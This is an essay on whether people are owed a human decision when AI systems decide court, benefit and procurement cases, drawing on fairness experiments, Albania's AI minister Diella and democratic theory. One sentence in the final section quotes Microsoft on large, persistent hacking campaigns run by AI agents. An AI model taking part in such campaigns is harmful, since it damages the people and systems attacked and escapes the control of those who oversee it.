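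Yuval Shany, an international lawyer who has chaired the United Nations Human Rights Committee, argues for recognising a right to a human decision in international human rights law. Such an argument can draw on existing treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, guarantees a hearing before "a competent, independent and impartial tribunal" and requires states to treat prisoners with respect for their inherent dignity. Its drafters surely assumed that people would sit on these tribunals, but they had no reason to consider AI judges, so their assumption doesn't show that they would have rejected them.

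The stronger argument for a new human right is about what governments may do in the future. Human rights protect people when governments find it convenient to treat them badly, and software makes this more convenient because it costs almost nothing per case. An ordinary statute protects them less, because a parliament can repeal it to save money, and the people who would lose a human hearing often have the least voting power. Article 22 itself may lose some of its force in the name of simplification.

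But human rights can also count against requiring a human decision-maker. Suppose a country has so few judges that people wait four years in prison for a trial, and an AI could hear their cases within a month. The Covenant also guarantees a trial without undue delay, and a government that insisted on human judges would leave these people in prison waiting for one. If there is a human right to a human decision, it must sometimes yield to other human rights.

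John Tasioulas takes a qualified position of this kind. He argues that the debate about AI judges has focused too much on whether their rulings are correct and too little on how they reach them. A good legal process offers an explanation, someone who answers for the decision, and reciprocity between the judge and the person judged. How much these values matter depends on the case, so Tasioulas doesn't rule out replacing judges with AI. A right to a human decision might protect a defendant facing prison but not a traveller claiming a refund for a late train.

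The philosopher Linda Eggert has also worked on how such a right could be justified. Any justification must explain why others *owe* a person a human decision. Many people's preference for one is not enough, because many would also prefer a judge who shares their politics, and nobody owes them that. Susienka tries to explain the obligation through an account of what doctors and judges owe to people in their care. Allan's idea of citizens taking part as equals is another attempt, and it fits state decisions better than private ones.

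### Dignity and expressive harm in Huq's argument

Huq does not make dignity itself one of the four grounds, because people use the word so loosely. He cites a survey that found five meanings in the US Supreme Court's opinions, and Schopenhauer's complaint that the word was a slogan for moralists who had no real basis for their views. He does discuss dignity under participation, where he argues that an impersonal machine may humiliate people less than a powerful stranger does. Similarly, he notes that users of a therapy chatbot find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged.

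This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that machines make people *feel* degraded, but it doesn't answer Susienka, who claims that a decision-maker should appreciate what is at stake for the person, whether or not the person feels slighted. Someone may be relieved to avoid an official's stare and still be owed an official who considers her case. Huq could fairly ask Susienka to explain more clearly what this appreciation involves, but he can't dismiss the claim by comparing levels of embarrassment.

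His grounds don't include expressive harm either, although he comes close to it. He observes that a court may strike down a government's action because it relied on race, even if the same action would have been lawful if taken for other reasons. So he accepts that the way a state acts can be wrong apart from its effects. But he examines only two faults of this kind in machine decisions, a lack of reasons and a reliance on generalisations. A state could avoid both faults and still convey that benefit claimants don't matter, for example by having judges decide companies' cases and software decide claimants'.

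Adding expressive harm to the argument would still not justify a general right to a human decision. The insult to the claimants lies in the difference in treatment, which the state could end by using the same software for companies. This supports a right to be treated no worse than others, which would entitle people to a human decision only where others like them still got one. Criminal punishment may be an exception. If a sentence has to condemn the offender on behalf of the community, and only a person can do that, then sending every offender an automated letter would make their treatment equal but would not remove the wrong.

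### What kind of right survives

An absolute right to a human decision would forbid machine decisions however many lives they saved. It would keep prisoners waiting for human judges and let Ruth die when the better formula would have saved her. The arguments for the right don't support making it absolute. A nearly absolute right is easiest to defend for criminal sentencing, partly because so little is lost there. A judge can take advice from software and then adopt the sentence as her own, so the losses are mostly her time and some consistency.

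For other weighty decisions, a defeasible right seems to be the most that can be defended. It should be harder to override when more is at stake for the person, and easier when the AI outperforms people by a wide margin or when the person agrees to let it decide. Article 22 partly follows this pattern, since it exempts trivial decisions and allows automated ones when the person consents. But its exceptions depend more on the legal setting than on whether there is a good enough reason to override the right. A legislature may authorise automated decisions, however serious, as long as it provides safeguards, and a bank that relies on the exception for contracts doesn't have to show that its software decides better than its staff.

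A right to appeal to a person is the least demanding version, and British law has largely adopted it. Huq's worry about extra errors counts against it, but the example of the benefit claims shows that an appeal can be worth having even when it leaves the number of errors unchanged. A second, more accurate program might be the better choice if the only aim were to correct errors, but it would not give people someone who hears them out and answers for the organisation.

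Whether this is enough to protect dignity depends on how many people can use it. Most recipients in the early trials of Robodebt never contacted the department, and it would be far-fetched to treat their silence as a choice to let the software decide. An agency that takes the right seriously would have to tell people plainly that a machine decided their case, and let them reach a person without a lawyer or a working computer. For the most serious decisions, such as ending someone's only income, it could have a person review the case before the decision takes effect, which would also protect the people least able to complain.

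The reviewer could look for facts that the system lacked, have it decide again with those facts, and refer the case to someone more senior if the rule itself seems to produce an absurd result. She does not need to redo the system's calculation, the step where she is most likely to add mistakes.

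## Experiments on human sign-off: what people object to

An agency could save money by having someone glance at each of the software's decisions and sign it, instead of having an official hear appeals and look for facts that the software lacked. Recent experiments suggest that many people would think the signed decision as fair as one made entirely by humans.

### A robot court

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man called John Smith, whose request is denied in every version. In one, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he has robbed a bank where a teller died of a heart attack, and he asks for a lighter sentence for manslaughter.

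The story also varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, and described the decider as highly competent in both cases. John either got a hearing or did not. When the algorithm decided, a hearing meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. The method of deciding was either easy or hard to understand. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

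| Change to the story | Effect on rating, first experiment | Effect on rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The method is easy to understand | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People saw a modest "fairness gap" between human and machine judges. In the second experiment, they rated an algorithm with both a hearing and an understandable method about as fair as a human with neither, but they rated a human with both as fairer.

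The gap was about 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for the prison sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. If people mainly objected to machines making weighty decisions, one would expect the gap to be clearly larger for up to ten extra years in prison than for a refund.

Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than beliefs about whether John had a voice or whether the decider understood his perspective. Much of the objection therefore seems to be about results, and the equal-results test would remove that part. But this analysis was exploratory, and someone who dislikes the idea of a machine judge may rate it as less accurate for that reason.

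### A judge who barely looks

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human review would close the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, each person assessed a sentencing, bail or arbitration decision made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who saw an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. The experiments also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. Human review eliminated the gap, even when it was brief.

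It eliminated the gap among White and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. This may be because people who expect judges to be prejudiced find a judge's involvement less reassuring. An experiment in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) fits this explanation. Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force had too few Black officers.

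Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own experiment complicates the finding about brief reviews, because people did reward real involvement. They asked people about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. People gave the highest ratings when an official used a machine's prediction as one piece of information, and the lowest when the machine decided alone. But an official who mostly went along with the machine scored about the same as one who decided without it.

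People don't always prefer human deciders. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, includes a study of university admissions in which people thought the algorithm was fairer.

### What people say they object to

Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US. The participants discussed using AI to diagnose strokes, screen job applicants, score credit and help enforce the law. They thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They also valued what the researchers call negotiability, the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work around the system. For example, a man who missed a benefit deadline because he was in hospital would need this flexibility.

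The workshops took place in 2019, and a language model that can read a person's letter and ask questions is less rigid than the systems people had in mind then. But nobody can negotiate with an official who spends ten seconds on the file. If the participants in the 2026 experiments wanted negotiability, they must have assumed that even a brief review would provide some.

Psychologists often describe resistance to machine decisions as algorithm aversion. On the main definition in Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, people show it when they prefer a human even though algorithms generally perform better. Sunstein and Gaffe offer five explanations:

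- People want to stay in control.
- They have a negative moral or emotional reaction to judgement by algorithms.
- They believe that human experts have special knowledge.
- They don't know why algorithms perform well.
- They forgive human errors more readily.

Thinking that people have special knowledge, or not knowing how well algorithms perform, are both reasons that concern results. The wish for control may explain why drivers ignore a navigation app, but a defendant doesn't control the decision whether a judge or an algorithm makes it. It may be irrational to forgive people's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's, though a judge can at least be sorry for a mistake.

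Only the moral reaction clearly supports Susienka's account of dignity. The word "aversion" makes this reaction sound like an irrational fear. Sunstein and Gaffe think preferring the worse decider appears to be a serious mistake, but they allow that there may be a good reason to favour a human judge in a particular case. It takes moral argument to decide whether the moral reaction points to such a reason, because listing it among the causes of a preference doesn't settle that question.

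### Reviewers who take the blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 does. Others are stricter, such as Washington State's requirement for "meaningful human review" when agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions. Green argues that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, whereas most of the evidence suggests that they can't do so reliably. For instance, reviewers tend to rely too much on the algorithm's advice.

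The people signing off sometimes also lack the information they need. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) discusses Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after considering risk scores from commercial software. The company kept its method secret, so the judge saw the scores but not how the software had produced them. Without the reasons behind a score, a judge can't tell how much weight it deserves. For example, the software takes age into account. Suppose a judge wants to be lenient because an offender is young, but his score is high largely for the same reason. If she increases the sentence because of the score, she may unknowingly cancel out her leniency.

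*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that people made fairer parole decisions when an AI's recommendations came with explanations about fairness. The experiment had only 48 participants, recruited online.

Green also argues that human oversight lets agencies and software companies push responsibility onto junior staff. Suppose a benefits referee in Nevada has five minutes for each case and signs a refusal that turns out to be wrong. The record shows that she approved it. The company can say its tool only made a recommendation, and her managers can say a trained person checked it. But her managers set the time limit, and they investigated whenever she disagreed with the tool. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

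Blaming the referee is fair only if she had enough time and information to find the mistake and could reject the recommendation without penalty. Otherwise she can complain that she is being blamed unfairly, and the claimant is no better off, because the person he can blame could not have prevented the error.

Most of Green's argument concerns errors, so it is weaker under the equal-results test. If the AI decides better than the referee would, her failure to correct it does less harm. The objection about blame is still strong, because even an excellent AI makes some mistakes and the referee would have to answer for all of them.

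### Whether people are indifferent or misled

People who are satisfied with a judge who barely looks at the case may not share the concern behind the dignity argument. Perhaps they want a person to have the final say, or just want an official's name at the bottom of the letter, and a ten-second review provides both.

Participants may instead overestimate what a brief review can catch. Someone who reads that a judge briefly reviewed a case may picture an experienced professional who can spot a problem at a glance. Each participant also saw only one procedure, so those who read about a brief review had no thorough one to compare it with. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

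An experiment could separate these explanations by showing participants a recording of the reviewer opening a file, scrolling for ten seconds and clicking "approve". Participants would also learn that she approved 998 of the last 1,000 recommendations, and would answer comprehension questions. If they now rate the procedure no higher than a fully automated court, the earlier ratings probably depended on a false belief about the review. If they still rate it as highly as a human court, they must value something that a nominal reviewer can provide.

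The researchers could vary whether the person signing off reads the whole file and, separately, whether she has to face the losing party at an appeal. Reading the file should matter more if people mainly want someone to consider their case, while facing the losing party should matter more if they mainly want someone to hold responsible. Participants would need to see evidence that the AI decides better and say whether they believe it, since many evidently doubted the algorithm in the robot court study. The results would mean more if the decisions affected participants' own pay.

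Even this experiment couldn't settle the moral question, because people can be wronged without minding. But the results would help us judge how much weight the objection deserves. If people understood exactly what the reviewer did and still wouldn't accept a slightly higher risk of error to get a more attentive reviewer, an agency would have little reason to accept that risk on their behalf.

The results would be most relevant to expressive harm, because what a practice conveys depends partly on how people understand it. If nearly everyone who knew the facts saw a quick signature as a mark of respect, it would be hard to argue that the signature was an insult. But if people see it that way only because they imagine a careful review, their acceptance rests on a false impression given by the agency. It would be more honest for the agency to remove the reviewer and tell people that software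 made the decision.

### The reviewer's dilemma

Even if the agency gives its reviewers enough time and they take the job seriously, a reviewer who always defers to the AI adds little human judgment, but overriding it may add errors because the AI decides better than the reviewer.

The invented agency from earlier, whose staff get 120 of 1,000 decisions wrong while its AI gets 40 wrong, shows how large the second problem can be. Let each decision be a yes or a no, and let a member of staff review all of them, judging each case as she would have done alone. She disagrees with the AI 100 times. She is right in 10 of these cases and the AI is right in 90. If she overrides the AI in a share *p* of the cases where she is right and a share *q* of those where she is wrong, the number of errors is

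40 − 10*p* + 90*q*.

She improves on the AI only if *p* is more than nine times *q*. If she overrides it every time they disagree, there are 120 errors, the same as if she had decided without it. A vague sense that something is wrong is unlikely to be accurate enough for her to improve on the AI, but a hospital letter that the AI never saw might be.

She could also form her own view and still sign when she disagrees with the software, because she knows that she is usually wrong when they disagree. Judge Joe's policy, by contrast, is to follow the algorithm without considering the sentence himself. She could honestly tell a benefit claimant that she would have decided otherwise, but that the software is right in nine out of ten such disagreements. A judge could hardly tell a burglar that she thinks he deserves six months but is giving him ten months because the software is more often right.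 She would be condemning him more severely than she thinks he deserves.

But it is also much harder to show that software outperforms judges at sentencing, so a judge who overrides it may not be adding an error. The dilemma is sharpest for decisions with answers that someone can check, such as how much a claimant earned in March, but there is usually less reason to insist on a person's judgement for these.

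### Hearing, explaining and answering

An agency could avoid the dilemma by letting the AI decide and giving people different work. An official could meet claimants, ask about their circumstances and add what she learns to the file before the AI decides. But if the software doesn't use her notes, her role would also be nominal, however kindly she listens.

The listener may not have to be human. In the robot court experiments, a hearing improved the ratings of both human and AI judges, and the researchers found no significant difference between the size of the two improvements. Some people will speak more freely to software, but others will need a human official who notices that they haven't understood the question.

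Explaining a decision is harder to separate from making it. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) bases rights to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,250 participants in which public decisions seemed fairer when the reasons given were sufficiently individualised. But an official explaining an AI's decision may give a plausible reason that played no part in it, especially when the AI has judged something like whether an excuse was reasonable.

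Answering for a decision is the easiest task to separate. A hospital's managers can answer for a surgeon's mistake without having been in the operating theatre. They can apologise, compensate the patient and change how the surgeons work. Likewise, a senior official who chose the AI and can suspend it or reopen its decisions is a much better person to hold responsible than a referee with five minutes per case. Green would put more of the burden at this level by requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm.

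Even under this arrangement, no person would have judged the claimant's case, and Susienka would think something important was missing. This loss is serious for the burglar, if only a person can condemn him. It seems much smaller for a student who owes A$600, provided an official has listened to her, can explain the debt and has the power to correct it. The Nevada plan would save nearly three hours on each ruling. If the agency spent even half an hour of that time talking to the claimant, she would get far more human attention than she does from a signature.

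## Albania's AI minister: democratic legitimacy

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and construction. A government's choice of a company to build a motorway isn't about any particular person, but every taxpayer pays for it. Even if an AI insulted nobody by making such decisions, it might still have no right to make them.

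### What Diella decides

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Tirana Times (2025), Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption* describes a plan for Diella to eventually handle all of the government's procurement decisions.

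The president's decree appointing Rama as prime minister also made him responsible for Diella. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged this provision in the Constitutional Court, along with another in the decree appointing the cabinet. According to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), they argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. They also argued that this infringed the constitutional safeguards for appointing ministers.

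The Court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026, mainly because it found that it lacked jurisdiction. The provisions set no general rule for it to review, the members of parliament were not a party to a dispute between state bodies, and Diella was not an office-holder whose eligibility it could examine. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports the full reasons, which the Court published a month later. They describe Diella as a tool for processing data in tenders, and neither a minister nor a ministry. The government had called Diella a minister, but it won partly because the Court found otherwise. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

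In practice Diella seems to decide very little, and there is no sign so far that it has awarded a contract. In August 2026 IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described its work on tenders as something Rama had promised for the future. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has also described using AI in procurement as a goal the government has yet to reach, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. On 17 November the government used Diella's avatar as a spokesperson, to present a plan for centralised procurement in a video message, as JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports.

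### Whether an AI can take a bribe

Rama's claim that an AI can't take bribes is true in a narrow sense, but a company that wants a contract can still bribe the people involved in awarding it. Suppose a city wants to buy buses, and an official takes a bribe to require a door width that only one manufacturer offers. An AI that compared the bids impartially would still give that manufacturer the contract.

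The people who run the system are another target. According to IntelliNews, prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The accusations matter even if nobody tampered with Diella, because Diella can be trusted only if those officials are honest.

Using one system for every tender might also make corruption cheaper, since someone who once had to bribe officials in dozens of offices might now need to bribe only one engineer. But an outside inspector could rerun all the awards with the bidders' names removed, so an AI could make procurement more honest if outsiders could test it. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* notes that details of how Diella's software will work have not been made public.

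### If it were honest

To apply the equal-results test, suppose Diella does award contracts, and more of them go to the bidder who best meets the published criteria than when ministers decide. Albanians could still object that nobody elected Diella and that they can't vote it out. They can vote Rama out, but an election is a crude way to protest about a bus contract, because voters have to judge the government's whole record at once.

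The American philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people should have an equal say in how their society is arranged because they disagree about it and each person's judgement tends to favour their own interests, often without their noticing. If a few people settle these disagreements, everyone else has reason to fear that their interests will count for less. Christiano's principle of public equality requires that people be able to *see* that their institutions treat them as equals. When people disagree about what equal treatment involves, he thinks the way to meet this requirement is to give each of them an equal say.

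Some Albanians may want contracts for school meals to go to the cheapest supplier, while others would pay more for food from local farms. If Diella favours the cheapest supplier, whoever chose that setting has had more say than everyone else. If the AI instead worked out the policy itself, no citizen would have more say than another, but only because none would have any. Choosing laws by lottery would achieve the same equality. Christiano can answer that people also have an interest in shaping the society they live in, and that a system can treat everyone equally and still neglect this interest.

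David Estlund, another American philosopher, accepts that some people know much more about politics than others, but denies that this entitles them to rule. "You might be correct," he replies, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which drug a patient needs, but that doesn't entitle her to force him to swallow it. Estlund holds that political power needs a justification that everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept. Any proposed group of experts will fail this requirement, because reasonable people can suspect the group of biases that nobody has detected yet.

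This objection still applies under the equal-results test, which lets us assume that Diella is more honest than ministers, but not that every reasonable Albanian could accept that it is. The philosopher Joseph Raz would probably be more sympathetic to Diella, because he ties authority to whether following it helps people act on the reasons they already have. Estlund's objection is also weaker when people can check the answer. If the law requires a contract to go to the lowest bid that meets the specification, anyone who can see the bids can tell whether the right company won.

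The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari are more concerned with how officials apply the law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy* (2022), they assume that an official's decision is legitimate only if it serves the legislature's ends, the reasons for it fit those ends, and the public can access those reasons. Machine learning threatens the last two conditions because the decision comes from statistical operations that may not correspond to any reason a citizen could examine. Their objection, like Lazar's argument that the powerful owe explanations, applies even when the decisions are good.

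Beckman and his colleagues don't conclude that officials must avoid machine learning. They would also ask whether the decisions it replaces were open and reasoned, and whether the surrounding institutions can supply reasons. A minister who took bribes did not give the public his real reasons, so an opaque Diella might be no worse in this respect. But a parliament could do better than either by requiring a system that publishes how it scored each bid.

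### Judges, central banks and corrupt ministers

Many powerful public officials are unelected. Central bankers can put thousands of people out of work by raising interest rates, and judges can overturn ministers' decisions. From 2013 to 2020 a Canadian ran the Bank of England, and few people in Britain thought this denied them an equal say in their government. So being unelected can't be enough to rule Diella out.

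Central banks are acceptable partly because legislatures create them, usually give them a goal such as low inflation, and can change their powers. A parliament could authorise an AI to award contracts in much the same way, and withdraw that authority if the AI did badly. The Albanian opposition complained that Diella's role had no basis in law. That objection is to how the government introduced the role, and a statute might answer much of it.

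The power to withdraw authority has to be real, however. If the state dismissed everyone who knew how to run a tender, parliament could legally abolish Diella but would have nobody to replace it. Central bankers also have to defend their decisions before a committee, and they can resign. A legislature could question an AI, but it would need a minister present too, because it can't threaten the AI with the loss of its career.

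The reply about corrupt ministers is even stronger. Suppose a parliament has voted to give road contracts to the cheapest competent bidder, and a minister gives one to a friend's company at twice the price. The friend's wishes have counted for more than those of all the voters whose representatives passed the law. This violates Christiano's own principle, and an AI that followed the law would give citizens a more equal say than the minister did. Voters could remove the minister for this only if they found out about it, and corrupt ministers try to hide such favours.

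### The non-delegable core

Zeynep Engin, a researcher on digital government, and her co-authors argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon et al., 2026) that good government needs both ability and legitimacy. They call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence". The tension between the two has a limit, which they call the non-delegable core. At this limit, legitimacy requires that people remain accountable for any decision that exercises governing authority, and no amount of technical ability can supply that accountability.

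One might object that AI could acquire the practical judgement that governing takes, such as knowing when the public is ready for a reform. Engin and colleagues consider this unresolved, but reply that their claim is about accountability and doesn't depend on how good the AI's output is, so it is meant to pass the equal-results test. Another objection is that refusing a better system hurts people. They accept that refusal can also fail the public, which is why they want people and machines to work together. They also deny that a human's formal presence is enough to make a decision accountable. The referee with five minutes to sign a benefits ruling, for example, has too little time to assess it.

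Much of this assumes that accountability is part of what governing *is*. Someone tired of corruption could answer that she would rather have honest contracts than government in that sense. Christiano gives her a better reason to care about accountability. Without it, whoever controls the system has power over her that she has no equal means of checking.

It is also unclear how much the core forbids. "Any decision" that exercises governing authority would include buying printer paper for a ministry, and if a person had to make every such decision, the state could automate almost nothing. Engin and colleagues describe the core as a demand about the structure around a decision, so it is more natural to read it as requiring that a minister answer for the system and be able to control it. On that reading, making Rama responsible for Diella met the requirement formally. For him to be responsible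 in practice, parliament would have to be able to find out why Diella chose a bid, and Rama would have to face political consequences if it chose badly. Given the investigation into the agency that built Diella, he would also need someone outside the agency to check Diella.

### Engel on legitimacy

In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the German legal scholar Christoph Engel (2026) asks whether legitimacy depends on the technology a government uses. He uses a distinction from political science. Power has *input* legitimacy when it comes from the voters, *output* legitimacy when it solves their problems, and *throughput* legitimacy when the procedure in between is good. Rama's promise of tenders without corruption appeals mainly to output legitimacy.

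Under German constitutional law, the legitimacy of an act of state depends on more than its results. Engel explains that the act should ideally rest on a decision of the legislature, and that the official who performs it should hold office through an appointment that can be traced back to parliament. An AI that applied a procurement statute could meet the first requirement but not obviously the second, since software holds no office. The law allows some exceptions that the state can justify, for example where a private body has superior expertise. Diella might qualify as such an exception if it awarded contracts honestly, but that would give it a much lower status than a minister's.

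Engel also describes an experiment on whether people value input for its own sake. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and had to pay 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations from a list of ten. A random draw chose the recipient by default, but participants could pay to replace it with a vote, under rules that gave each voter more or less influence. They paid more for more influence, and were more honest about their taxes when they had it. But most of them believed, correctly, that others would also choose recipients they found acceptable. Engel and his colleagues concluded that people wanted a say mainly to get the result they wanted.

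This is a problem for anyone who thinks voters prize participation in itself. But the participants could only choose between a vote and a random draw. They couldn't choose what an accurate AI would offer, a system that reliably picks an acceptable recipient without asking them. Their motives also don't settle what they were owed. Even if a man wants a vote only to get a new bus stop, it would be unfair to give everyone except him a vote.

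Engel thinks AI could strengthen democracy in some ways. It makes organising a new party cheaper, and it can help voters compare the parties' positions or help a government simulate a policy's effects before adopting it. He thinks human supervisors would probably notice if a language model invented facts while helping to draft a law, and he is more concerned about undisclosed values.

He and his colleagues gave four language models several versions of the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about sacrificing one person to save five. All four were more willing than people to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one. When saving the five meant pushing a man off a bridge, or sacrificing a patient who would otherwise have lived, Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant and the other three models were not. A health ministry that used one of these models to draft its triage rules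 would be adopting, perhaps without knowing it, a moral view that voters had no part in choosing.

### Predicting votes in place of voting

One might try to solve this problem by having the AI follow the public's values instead of its developer's. Language models can already estimate how someone would rate a proposal from what they have said about other proposals. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) discusses proposals to simulate whole citizens' assemblies in a similar way. It also mentions Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a supercomputer briefly interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country.

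Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no pre-existing collective will for a computer to find. What people want depends partly on how they are asked. An ordinary poll records quick reactions to a fixed list of options. A deliberative poll, which lets participants study and discuss an issue first, can produce different answers from the same people. An AI that predicts what the public wants would have to predict one set of answers or the other, and neither is obviously what the public really wants.

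The problem remains even if the AI knows everyone's preferences perfectly. The Marquis de Condorcet showed this in the eighteenth century. Suppose a town can afford one project, and its voters fall into three equal groups.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | School | Clinic | Bridge |
| Group 2 | Clinic | Bridge | School |
| Group 3 | Bridge | School | Clinic |

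Two-thirds of the town prefers the school to the clinic, two-thirds prefers the clinic to the bridge, and two-thirds prefers the bridge to the school. If the town votes on two projects first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. This means what the town builds depends on the order of the votes. The voters' preferences don't determine which order is right, so people need to agree on a procedure before there is any result to predict.

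Now suppose they have agreed on one, and that an AI can predict exactly how everyone would vote next Sunday. Authorising a government still seems to require that people actually vote, even if cancelling the vote would save money and not change who takes office. Some acts have their effect only because the person performs them. For example, a woman is not engaged just because her sister correctly predicts that she would accept a marriage proposal. Cancelling the vote would also leave the losers worse off, because they would have to trust whoever runs the model instead of sending observers to the count. Public equality requires that people be able to see that each vote counted the same.

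Cancelling elections could eventually undermine the predictions too. Many people think about a policy because they will have to vote on it, and if they never had to, the AI would have fewer considered opinions to predict.

Revel and Pénigaud would use such tools to show people where they agree and disagree, but would not make the results binding. This could do real good. Few people on night shifts attend council meetings, and a model that estimated their views might reveal that they want a different bus route. The council should then ask them whether they do.

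### Setting ends and applying rules

Suppose two companies bid to build a school. Company A asks for €4 million and its plans score 70 out of 100 for quality. Company B asks for €4.4 million and scores 90. On price, the cheaper bid gets 100 points and the other gets 100 × 4/4.4, or about 91. If price has a weight of *w* and quality has the rest, the totals are

A: 100*w* + 70(1 − *w*)
B: 91*w* + 90(1 − *w*).

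Company A wins if *w*, the weight for price, is above about 0.69, and Company B wins if it is below. At 0.6, B wins 90.6 to 88. At 0.8, A wins 94 to 90.8.

Choosing the weight means deciding how much the public should pay for a better school. No fact about the two companies settles this, and citizens can reasonably disagree about it, so Christiano's and Estlund's arguments apply in full. An AI might advise on the choice or show who would win under each weight, but people with a mandate from the voters should make it. Even if the AI would choose more wisely, wisdom alone doesn't give it the right to settle a dispute between equals.

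Once a legislature has publicly set the weights, whoever applies them to choose the winner has no authority to change them. A minister who ignores them has less claim to represent the voters than a program that follows them. An AI could apply the weights if it published its scores and if a minister whom voters can remove could in practice suspend it.

Many rules don't separate the two tasks so clearly. A score for "quality" might include the number of apprentices a builder trains or the carbon its concrete produces. If the law doesn't specify whether these count, whoever scores the bids also decides what the school is for. The objection from democratic legitimacy therefore covers setting ends, and also applying rules insofar as they leave ends open. Diella would have to refer a question such as whether to count apprentices to a minister or to parliament, and the answer would have to be public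 before the next tender.

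## Giving advanced AI general authority to decide

Diella was supposed to award contracts under criteria that people had written. A much bolder proposal is to give standing authority over most public and professional judgments to an AI that makes them better than people do, by the standard appropriate to each. It would sentence burglars, rank patients for liver transplants and decide how much a town should spend on a better school, without needing approval for each decision.

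How close AI is to deciding better than people in late 2026 depends on the kind of judgment. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in every run of a legal test, while federal judges gave it about half the time. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes models that "take more consequential actions in the world" and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Microsoft expects superintelligent systems to surpass people at most tasks within the next decade, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). Less welcome evidence of ability appears in Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026), which quotes the company on "large scale, highly coordinated, and persistent hacking campaigns" by AI agents. But greater ability doesn't make every comparison with people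 easier, and there is still no agreed way to show that an AI sentences offenders better than a judge does.

### What happens to the objections as AI improves

Greater accuracy does not weaken Susienka's objection. When a system that errs once in 200 cases ends a patient's cover for her treatment, the decision may be correct, but nobody who could appreciate her loss has considered it. However, the objection that people have a claim to be judged as individuals does get weaker as AI gets better at taking unexpected facts into account.

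The demand for reasons could count for or against giving an AI authority. A capable AI should explain a simple debt better than an official who has five minutes. But if it decides better than people because it weighs thousands of considerations that nobody could hold in mind at once, any explanation short enough to read would be a simplification. A claimant could refute that explanation without addressing the real grounds of the decision.

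Expressive harm can even reverse, so that withholding AI becomes the insult. Having software decide benefit claims insults claimants as long as people see it as the cheap option. Once everyone knows that AI makes far fewer mistakes, companies will want it for their own disputes. If the state then gave companies AI and left claimants with overworked officials, it would be insulting the claimants. Criminal sentencing may be different, because if only a person can condemn a burglar, AI's greater accuracy doesn't remove the objection to using it.

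The objection from democratic legitimacy grows stronger as AI gets better at making decisions. A mediocre AI would get little power, and voters could catch many of its mistakes. A very good one would make more decisions, fewer people could check them, and each year fewer would remember how to do without it. Estlund's question of why expertise should give anyone the authority to rule applies whether the AI is slightly or vastly better than ministers, but the answer matters much more when the AI is vastly better, because it would have more power.

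### If an AI could answer for what it does

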